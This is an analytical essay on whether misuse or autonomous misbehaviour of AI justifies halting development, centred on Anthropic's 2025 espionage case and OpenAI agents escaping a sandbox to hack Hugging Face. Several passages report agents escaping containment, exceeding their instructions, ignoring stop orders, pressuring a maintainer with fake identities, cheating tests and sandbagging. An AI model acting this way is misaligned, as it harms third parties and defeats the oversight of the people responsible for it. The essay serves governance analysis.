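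The accidents of 2014 resemble a failure of containment more than AI misalignment, because a virus does not pursue a goal and the accidents were human errors. But as with the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody wanted the outcome and there was no culprit to ban.

The government hoped to finish its review within a year, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not publish its framework for deciding which studies to fund until December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. Anyone who proposes a short halt on AI training until the rules are ready should expect a similar delay.

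### The flu researchers' pause and the policy of 2026

Concern about misuse also played a part in 2014. The October statement cited both biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). The combination of the two concerns went back to a dispute over two studies in which researchers had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily between ferrets. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that in December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work.

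On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. Fear of misuse had started the controversy, but their letter seemed designed partly to calm fears of an accidental release, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, acknowledged that the organisers also worried that a government might stop the research. The pause lasted about a year instead. It was still in place when Science News (2012) reviewed the year's events, and the work resumed after Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that some countries had met the aims of the pause.

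This case counts against the view, since scientists halted a line of research partly because it might be misused, though no misuse had happened. Access rules looked inadequate because, although the government can lock up a virus and check the people who handle it, any competent laboratory can try the method once a journal has printed it. Published model weights pose much the same problem.

American policy on this research has since come to depend even less on how the harm would come about. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for gain-of-function research and implied that such work could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but the order again reflected worry about an accident. The broader policy that followed, the U.S. government's *United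 States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Researchers who find that their project may meet this definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The ban depends on how dangerous the result would be, whether the feared route to harm is a leak or an attack. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, so the government used restrictions on access alongside a halt rather than as an alternative to it. However, the policy covers only federally funded work and leaves purely computational research mostly unrestricted.

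### Aviation: September 11 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The hijackers of September 11, 2001 turned airliners that worked as designed into weapons. The lasting response mostly restricted who could board an aircraft and what they could bring or reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security*, a law signed that November created the Transportation Security Administration and a federal workforce of screeners, required checks of all hold luggage for explosives, expanded the air marshal service and ordered stronger cockpit doors. Stronger doors changed the aircraft itself, so even here the remedy went beyond controlling people. But nobody stopped airlines from flying or manufacturers from building while these measures took effect over the following months and years.

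The 737 MAX was a case of a faulty machine. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every 737 MAX in the United States. The FAA explained in its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), that new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between the crashes, which raised the "possibility of a shared cause", and that the aircraft in the series had nearly identical designs.

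This restates the argument about successors. If the fault lies in a design, every aircraft built to that design may have it, and replacing the pilots will not help. Investigators traced both crashes to MCAS, a new flight control system that pushed the nose down, apparently because of faulty sensor data. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blamed Boeing's management, its assumptions about how pilots would react, and weak oversight by the FAA.

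The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is weaker support for an AI halt than it first appears, because it took two crashes. After the first, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to recover from a nose-down movement. According to the trade magazine FlightGlobal, the FAA's own analysts estimated in December 2018 that the flaw, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the aircraft kept flying until the second crash. Few people would now defend that delay, but it shows that regulators may not treat one unintended failure as enough reason for a halt.

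The grounding also applied to only one series of aircraft, and the FAA could still permit flights without passengers for testing and repairs. It was closer to withdrawing an AI model than to halting AI development. It ended on 18 November 2020, when the FAA ordered specific corrections and let airlines return each aircraft to service after making them and completing any required training, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Regulators could set those conditions because investigators had found the faulty part.

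The widest halt in either field was a response to misuse. On the morning of September 11, 2001, the FAA stopped all civilian departures and then ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land. Dwyre (2021), using the agency's records, reports in *Shutting Down the Sky* that more than 4,500 aircraft were in the air and that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. Officials could not stop only the dangerous flights because they could not tell which others, if any, had hijackers aboard.

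Flights resumed two days later, at 11 a.m. on 13 September, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Airports could reopen as they complied with new security measures, though Boston's Logan, where two of the hijacked flights had begun, stayed closed longer, according to FlightGlobal. The halt gave the authorities time to introduce access controls, and it ended once the first of these were in place.

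| Event | Source of the danger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings, 2001 | Deliberate attack | All civilian flights in the United States | About two days |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Deliberate attack | Access for people and laboratories without approval | Still in force, with approved research continuing |
| Bird flu studies, 2012 | Fear of misuse and of accidents | Experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | About a year |
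| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Human error, with some concern about misuse | New federal funding for certain virus experiments | More than three years |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Faulty design | US flights by one series of aircraft | 20 months |

Unintended harm led to the longer stoppages, roughly as the view predicts. But a handful of famous cases cannot establish a rule, and these better fit the rule that authorities stop an activity when they cannot narrow the danger down to particular people or parts, and let it resume when they can. The danger is often hard to narrow down after an accident or design fault. This is less often true of deliberate attacks, because there is usually someone to find and exclude, but on September 11 nobody could say who that was.

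Under this rule, the 2025 spying campaign gave no grounds for a halt, because Anthropic could identify and ban the accounts involved. A wave of serious attacks by people whom no developer could distinguish from other users would give grounds for one, even if every model involved followed its instructions.

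## The view that both kinds should count the same

Someone might agree that authorities stop an activity when they cannot isolate the danger, but still deny that it matters whether a person or a model chose the harm. There are three separate arguments for that denial. The first is about how AI agents work, the second is about what developers knew, and the third is about what victims suffer and which abilities made the harm possible.

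### Ngo: agents make misuse and misalignment look alike

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses a model that is only a tool has to do much of the work, but misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something on its own. After that instruction, Ngo argues, an agent that obeys a criminal behaves much like an agent with a harmful aim of its own. The two cases differ only in how they start, and he doubts that this is the best basis for sorting threats.

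The two intrusions partly support his view, since the agents' actions were hard to tell apart. But in 2025, GTG-1002's operators did more than start the intrusion; they kept approving what Claude did next. That difference between the two cases will shrink as agents need fewer approvals.

Ngo makes his case in two halves. The technical half is that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the work that would prevent misalignment:

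| Concern about a misaligned model | Matching concern about misuse | Shared technical problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model may do something harmful | A user may ask for something harmful | Building systems to monitor activity |
| The model may behave well for a long time and then switch to a different plan | Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model harmful | Finding the rare inputs that radically change its behaviour |
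| One model may pass another a hidden message that gets it to do harm | A person may write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training | Stopping an input from causing harmful behaviour |

On the OpenAI agents' message board, posts by a few agents drew hundreds of others into the attack. This resembles the case in the last row, except that the messages were not hidden.

The governance half of the argument is that each category contains threats that call for opposite policies. People usually discuss biological weapons as a problem of misuse by terrorists who obtain an open-weight model, which is a reason to keep weights secret. Ngo thinks military programmes are the more likely source of the worst biological weapons, and states will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. If states are the main worry, publishing weights might even help, because defenders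 could use the models too. Misalignment threats vary just as much. A misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that serves a million customers or runs throughout a major military.

Ngo suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He thinks defenders usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. He cares more about a coalition's size. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it.

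This is a good objection to the idea that misuse calls only for tighter access. Access controls may keep a model from a terrorist, but they do nothing about a government or company that already has it, and they could increase that holder's advantage over everyone else. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on how AI could go wrong, raises the same worry. It describes control by AI and control by a small unelected group as bad futures, and opposes reserving advanced AI for a few. But it favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, which shows that someone can fear both kinds of harm and still not want a halt.

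The best reply to the technical half of Ngo's argument comes from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, who treat the two categories separately because the defences differ. They try to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous abilities. To deal with misalignment, they first try to train the model to behave well, and then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training fails. They use monitoring and access control for both purposes, which supports Ngo. However, access control against misalignment restricts the model rather than its users, and a developer could be good at one kind of restriction and bad at the other.

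Who is in charge does matter for governance when someone has to respond to an incident, because a ban works only on people. The agents at OpenAI also fit Ngo's definition poorly, because they took control of other people's machines to cheat on a test, and power was at most a means. His proposal is more useful for planning defences than for choosing a response, and he did not present it as a case for a halt.

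### Krueger: developers knowingly ran the risk

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, objects to dividing AI disasters into accidents and misuse. In early 2023 he posted *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* on a forum ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad). He argued that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests that a villain planned it and the technology did exactly what the villain wanted. He thinks neither description will usually fit. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are somewhat selfish, and many will accept some risk of disaster in return for a large personal benefit. He compares the problem to climate change and expects negligence to be the norm unless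 regulation prevents it.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) found categories like these two less helpful when applied to specific scenarios. In one of her scenarios, an AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of resources that they do not own or care about.

Krueger's objection applies to both intrusions. A company that releases a capable model knows that some people will try to attack others with it, and one that trains a persistent agent and tests its hacking with the safeguards off knows that the agent might escape. Both companies risk other people's safety before any spy or agent acts. If taking that risk is the real wrong, a decision to halt should depend on the risks developers are taking much more than on whether a person or an AI carries out the intrusion.

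There is good evidence that the industry knew of the general danger. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that this was an open secret among them. That does not prove that anyone at OpenAI foresaw this particular attack, but the company had specific warnings from May onwards and kept testing.

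By March 2026, four months before that attack, Krueger was calling for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments could achieve by controlling or eliminating the specialised chips it needs. In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) he described three incidents in three weeks, including one in which an AI agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her orders to stop. He wrote that creating systems that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, which is a crime, and that prosecution should be an option. When OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, Common Dreams quoted his response to people who praised the company's openness: "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk".

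Several commenters on the 2023 post pointed out that an accident can be somebody's fault. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned plenty of blame. One commenter thought it was important to be able to say whether the people who switched on a deadly AI had wanted it to kill, because newcomers tend to assume that only bad actors could make AI dangerous. Krueger agreed that it was worth telling people that misuse is not the only risk, but he did not think the distinction helped them understand the risks.

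A more serious difficulty is that blaming the developer does not settle what to do next. Law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, largely agrees with Krueger about responsibility. She writes that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. In her view, describing the machine as too powerful to contain flatters the company and pushes Congress towards kill switches. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for in-house testing. These measures could make companies more careful without stopping development.

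Krueger's argument from blame supports a shutdown only if no developer will be careful enough. He argues that competition pushes all of them to cut corners. He also believes that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and he expects no amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Although he rejects the dichotomy between misuse and misbehaviour, his case for a shutdown depends heavily on this prediction, which is mainly about AI that acts against people's wishes.

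### The same harm and the same ability

If criminals had sent the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the company would have had to rebuild the same machines and replace the same credentials. Someone who cares mainly about victims may see no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The forum writer YonatanK applies this reasoning to the worst outcomes. He argues that if most people will die either way, it is "rather academic" whether other people prompted the AI to kill them or it acted on its own. He compares misalignment to the fear that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. In this analogy, successful alignment is like a test that goes to plan, after which somebody drops a working bomb on a city. He worries that automation will make most people's labour unnecessary, and that a small group will then have the motive and the weapons to kill them.

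YonatanK does not say that nobody should care about the difference between the two risks. His point is that they add up, so people who fear either one have a shared interest in stopping AI early. Some made-up numbers show how this could affect a decision to halt. Suppose that misuse of future models has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment has the same chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

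1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

Someone who thinks a halt is justified only if it removes a risk of more than 8% would reject a halt because of either danger alone, but would support one because of both together. This reasoning holds only if the halt would prevent both. The two dangers can count equally in the total even if people learn more about the future from one kind of incident than from the other.

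YonatanK overstates the case when he says the combined risks guarantee that AI will be lethal for the average person. His conclusion requires that whoever controlled the technology would want most people dead and be able to kill them, but he gives only a possible motive. The argument from addition does not depend on such a strong claim.

Victims suffer equally from misuse and misbehaviour, but this is a weaker reason for a halt than it might seem. A family that loses its home to arson is as badly off as one that loses it to faulty wiring, but only the second fire is a reason to stop installing that wiring. Severity matters because it shows what is at stake, but people also need to know what would prevent the next case.

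A better argument for ignoring the cause is that misuse and misbehaviour can require the same capability. A model that cannot break into a well-defended network cannot do so for a criminal or on its own initiative. A rule that stops development at a certain level of hacking ability would therefore guard against both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, contains rules of this sort. Its thresholds cover both what a model could help someone do and what it could do alone. At the highest level, called Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule can also take effect before any incident, because developers can test for the ability.

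### What a misaligned model can hide

The main reply to these arguments is that a misused model has no need to hide anything from its user, while a misaligned one may need to deceive the people testing it. A model that helps a terrorist can plan the attack openly with him, and he can do what the model cannot, such as getting a pathogen made in a laboratory. A model with a harmful aim of its own has no willing partner, at least at first, and the people around it would stop it if they knew its aim.

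To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, a developer can ask its own staff to try. Shah and colleagues propose giving these testers advantages over a real attacker, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a determined criminal might put in. If the testers still fail, that is fairly good evidence of safety. Testing for misalignment is harder because a model might behave well only when its input looks like a test. Shah and colleagues also warn that using a monitor's findings to train a model may teach it to conceal bad behaviour.

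OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for Astra, a model the company was about to release, reports results on both misuse and misbehaviour. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems and cheat. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

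The jailbreak result shows fairly clearly that people who use such tricks will sometimes succeed, so OpenAI needs other defences for when they do. Astra's clean record on cheating is encouraging, but it could mean either that the model keeps to limits or that it detected the trap. Those figures contain no evidence that Astra deceived anyone, though a deceptive model could have produced the same result. CSIS adds that researchers who provoke misaligned behaviour in stress tests cannot fully explain why it arises or be confident of preventing it.

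The safeguards also depend on the cause, even at OpenAI, whose rule for halting ignores it. For malicious users, OpenAI lists refusals, monitoring of use and access limited to trusted people. For a misaligned model, it lists reliable obedience to instructions, close oversight and a design that prevents the model from taking harmful actions. Only the second set would have helped against the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI now wants such safeguards for Astra during internal development as well as after release.

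The reply from deception allows either danger to trigger a halt, but it rules out using the same evidence for both dangers to end one. A developer might show that outsiders can no longer misuse a model while knowing little about what the model would do unsupervised. A capability rule also depends on accurate test results, and a model could deliberately do badly to stay below the threshold, so testers have to consider misalignment even if the rule ignores it as a cause. OpenAI calls this deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and says it would either find a way round it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

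### What such a rule would have required after each intrusion

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A severity rule that used this definition would not have required a halt after either intrusion. California's law on frontier AI did not even oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under a much lower threshold, the 2025 campaign would have been the more likely of the two to trigger a halt, because it probably did more lasting damage. A severity rule also ignores near misses, which is its obvious weakness.

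A capability rule leads to a different answer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy did not bind Anthropic, but it can serve as a test for both cases.

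The 2025 campaign does not meet the threshold for a halt. Its operators were too closely involved, so it showed only what Claude could do with human help. At most, it suggested that Claude had reached the lower level OpenAI calls High, which requires stronger safeguards but no halt. A cautious developer would also have wanted to test how far Claude could get without the operators.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the same rule arguably did require a halt. No human approved any step, and the agents used previously unknown flaws to get out and attack another company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted three policy specialists who thought the models had reached, or appeared to have reached, the Critical level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the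 rule's wording left room for dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels". It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was well defended enough to count.

OpenAI never designated either model behind the attack as Critical. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it designated its first Critical model, Astra, which had no part in the intrusion. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the intrusion and early test results for Astra.

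So a capability rule, which ignores who chose the harm, would still have treated the two intrusions differently, because the models needed different amounts of human help. Who chose the harm would matter less if a group like GTG-1002 gave a future model a one-sentence order to steal secrets from 30 companies and the model did everything else. Someone who thinks only autonomous misbehaviour justifies a halt would ban the group and continue training. The capability rule would require the developer to stop, since the next person to give that order might be harder to find.

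## The view that neither kind justifies a halt

Some people think a halt would be the wrong response to either kind of incident, even when a culprit is hard to find. They argue that a developer that halts after a case of misuse also stops making tools for the people who defend against misuse. They blame an autonomous incident on the company that ran a test carelessly, and think the remedy is to make companies more careful.

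### Attackers and defenders need the same abilities

In its report on the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the aim is to exploit it or to fix it. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for security testing and wrote little malicious software.

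The argument also assumes that attackers will get capable models whatever one developer does. Anthropic expects the group's techniques to spread, and thinks that less experienced and less well-funded groups can now attempt large attacks. If that is right, a developer that stops takes help away from defenders while attackers turn to other models. Anthropic adds that defenders will benefit only if they start using AI to detect threats, look for weaknesses and respond to attacks.

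OpenAI (2026) made the same case when it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It wrote that security teams need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do and to fix them at machine speed.

Anthropic's main evidence is that its investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign. A halt on training would not have prevented this, because that model was already in service. The example is a good reason not to withdraw a model after misuse, but a weaker reason to train its successor. To justify the successor, Anthropic also needs to assume that attackers' models will keep improving.

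Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws. Defenders find and fix a share *d* of them, and attackers then look for flaws and would find a share *a* of the original 100. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can use is:

100 × *a* × (1 − *d*)

| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
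| Both sides have weak models | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Both sides have better models | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Only the attackers' models improve further | 90% | 50% | 45 |
| Both sides' models improve further | 90% | 90% | 9 |

The worst outcome here, and the one Anthropic fears, is a halt that stops only the defenders' models from improving. But the first two rows show that better models for both sides can make things worse for a while. If a halt bound everyone at the first row, defenders would be safer than at the second. The defensive argument therefore needs evidence of how good both sides already are, and neither company gave any when making it.

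The calculations also assume that defenders search first and that everyone installs their fixes. Slow updates would leave more flaws for attackers to use. But if attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first.

The argument is weaker outside computing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from August 2026, holds that attackers generally have the advantage. If someone released a deadly pathogen, AI could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

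### The forensic work that commercial models refused

The Hugging Face intrusion gave opponents of restriction a vivid example. Hugging Face had detected the attack partly with AI, which it uses to pick out real threats from everyday security alerts. It then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log of the intruder's actions. This meant giving a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

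Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house.

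Hugging Face called this an asymmetry because the providers' rules hindered the victim while no usage policy restrained the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that American companies increasingly limit how far their best models can help people secure software, partly because the US government might impose export controls. Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such limits, and users could probably remove any they had. He thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect.

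The episode is a strong objection to filters that assess a request without information about who sent it. It is a much weaker argument for training a more capable model, because a model that anyone could already download was enough for the investigation. A halt on training would not have slowed the investigation.

Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. OpenAI let Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, while leaving the general filters in place.

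### The charge that "rogue AI" hides negligence

The main argument against a halt over the Hugging Face intrusion starts with the people who ran the test. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and used to work on safety engineering for OpenAI as a contractor. She told Booth that sandboxes, isolated environments for running untrusted software, are "notoriously insecure". She said this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf has also audited systems of the kind used in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. She said large technology companies have a very different idea of what counts as safe from the one used there.

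Khlaaf was harsher in an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She said that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented this incident", and that talk of autonomous models is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company from responsibility and makes its products sound unstoppable.

Other security specialists agreed. Klonick quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She describes OpenAI's account of the event as both an apology and an advertisement, and borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value. She also warns that lawmakers will find a badly chosen rule hard to undo, and gives the rule behind website cookie notices as an example.

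Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, treat the intrusion as a series of ordinary failures in safeguards. They see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They also point to OpenAI's response after the intrusion. The company confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found one version still running. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it.

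The proposed remedies are better engineering and legal liability. Wood, a lawyer, says in *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?* that before using an agent, a company should know what the agent can reach, which credentials it can use, which actions need human approval and how to stop it. He thought it was too early to call OpenAI negligent based on the first reports. But he argues that a company still has a duty to take reasonable care when an agent's autonomy makes the harm harder to foresee, and that "The AI did it" is no defence.

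Liability has limits as a replacement for a halt. Somebody has to bring a claim, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company would not take legal action for the time being, although he wanted a way to hold companies accountable. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) calls the underlying legal question untested. Public authorities may act instead. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The threat of damages also stops deterring a company once the harm exceeds what it could ever pay, so liability suits intrusions like this one better than catastrophes.

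### Did the models only do as they were told?

Some commentators go further and deny that the models misbehaved. Wood writes that the agent was "perfectly obedient, but to a flawed objective". Governance Intelligence reported that Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system followed specific instructions. Asked whether the agent had run amok, the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that it had not.

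These commentators are right that nothing in the record suggests rebellion or malice. But pursuing a goal is different from following instructions, and many of OpenAI's agents carried on with the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their instructions. Like a courier who drives through a garden to deliver a parcel on time, they pursued the goal they were given but were not perfectly obedient.

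NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* reports a more careful version from Justin Cappos, a professor at the university, who explained that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them not to. This fits the evidence better, but it weakens the case against a halt, because if training produced the disregard for limits, repairing the sandbox won't remove that disregard.

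The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found behaviour that is even harder to describe as following instructions. In one test, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. According to Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, the institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

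### Would careful engineering be enough?

Proving that developers were negligent does not rule out a halt. Krueger also blames developers, and he wants a global shutdown. Someone who prefers better engineering to a halt has to show that it would work and that companies would do it.

An OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth anonymously doubted the first of these. The employee said related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time and staff always tried to close the gaps, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Anthropic also disclosed in April 2026 that one of its researchers had received an email from a model that had gained access it was not supposed to have. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic checked its records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments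 and hacked into three organisations.

Khlaaf has a reasonable answer to the employee. Patching closes each route as somebody discovers it, while disconnecting the computer from the internet closes many at once. A test run offline would probably not have reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents don't prove that containment is hopeless either, because two companies can have the same bad practices.

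But isolation is much more practical for tests than for ordinary work. Even OpenAI's test agents needed to download software, and customers want agents that can use websites, email and other companies' systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that companies should strengthen containment but also prepare in case even the best practices are not good enough. The Center for AI Safety expects that computer security will take years to catch up and that more escapes will happen in the meantime unless companies slow development.

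OpenAI itself called the intrusion a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Critics such as Khlaaf have reason to distrust that phrase, since it draws attention away from the staff who let the test continue. But the outside investigators also found that no human had directed the attack.

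OpenAI's main answer to the risks it warned about was stronger safeguards, though it also listed "pacing capabilities when needed" among the ways to keep ahead of them. It did not present its warning as a reason to halt AI development in general. It expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and neither better engineering nor a halt at OpenAI would contain those models.

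### What rivals would do during a halt

Competition makes it harder to believe that companies will be careful without outside pressure. Cappos said it gives them little incentive to adopt safety controls that their rivals don't use. Opponents of a halt argue that if one company stops after an incident, its competitors will carry on, and they may have the same faults. The company most likely to stop is also one that found and disclosed an incident. If disclosure regularly led to a halt, companies would have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

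Politicians usually make the argument in terms of competition between countries. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its lead to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The objection has some force after a case like the 2025 campaign, because an American halt would not stop a state-sponsored group from using Chinese models. It is weaker after an autonomous incident, because a lead gives a country little security if keeping it means training models the country cannot control.

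In an open letter that July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies accepted the competitive problem but drew a different conclusion. According to the Center for AI Safety, they asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow AI development together. Companies and countries would need to be able to check that the others were complying.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States should pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as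 it could without falling behind.

Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An intrusion that ordinary precautions would have prevented is weak evidence of that, while repeated incidents of models acting on their own at companies that had taken those precautions would be much stronger evidence.

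## Whether an incident can be sorted by cause in time

Anyone who wants to halt development after misuse or misbehaviour, but only one of them, has to find out which has happened. The victim of an attack by AI agents mostly sees what the agents did, and that looks much the same whether a criminal sent them or nobody did. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of how quickly investigators can tell the difference, because the victim and the developer began separate investigations before realising they were looking at the same case.

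### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. It suggested that the agents used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both explanations implied misuse, and both were wrong. The company had reported the attack to the police, and according to Fortune (2026), it had also gone to the FBI before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

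An early clue that the intruder was not an ordinary thief was what it searched for. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was looking through cybersecurity datasets rather than for anything a human attacker could sell, Tom's Hardware reported. But a criminal might want hacking material too, and much of the other evidence was misleading. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, explained for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, that the agents had scattered test code that nobody could tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). They had also left evidence that they had partly made up, without meaning to mislead anyone. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because that was safer than trying to work out which traces were real.

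OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison, whose chronology follows OpenAI's earlier conference talk, dates this to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test, and nothing about the activity suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

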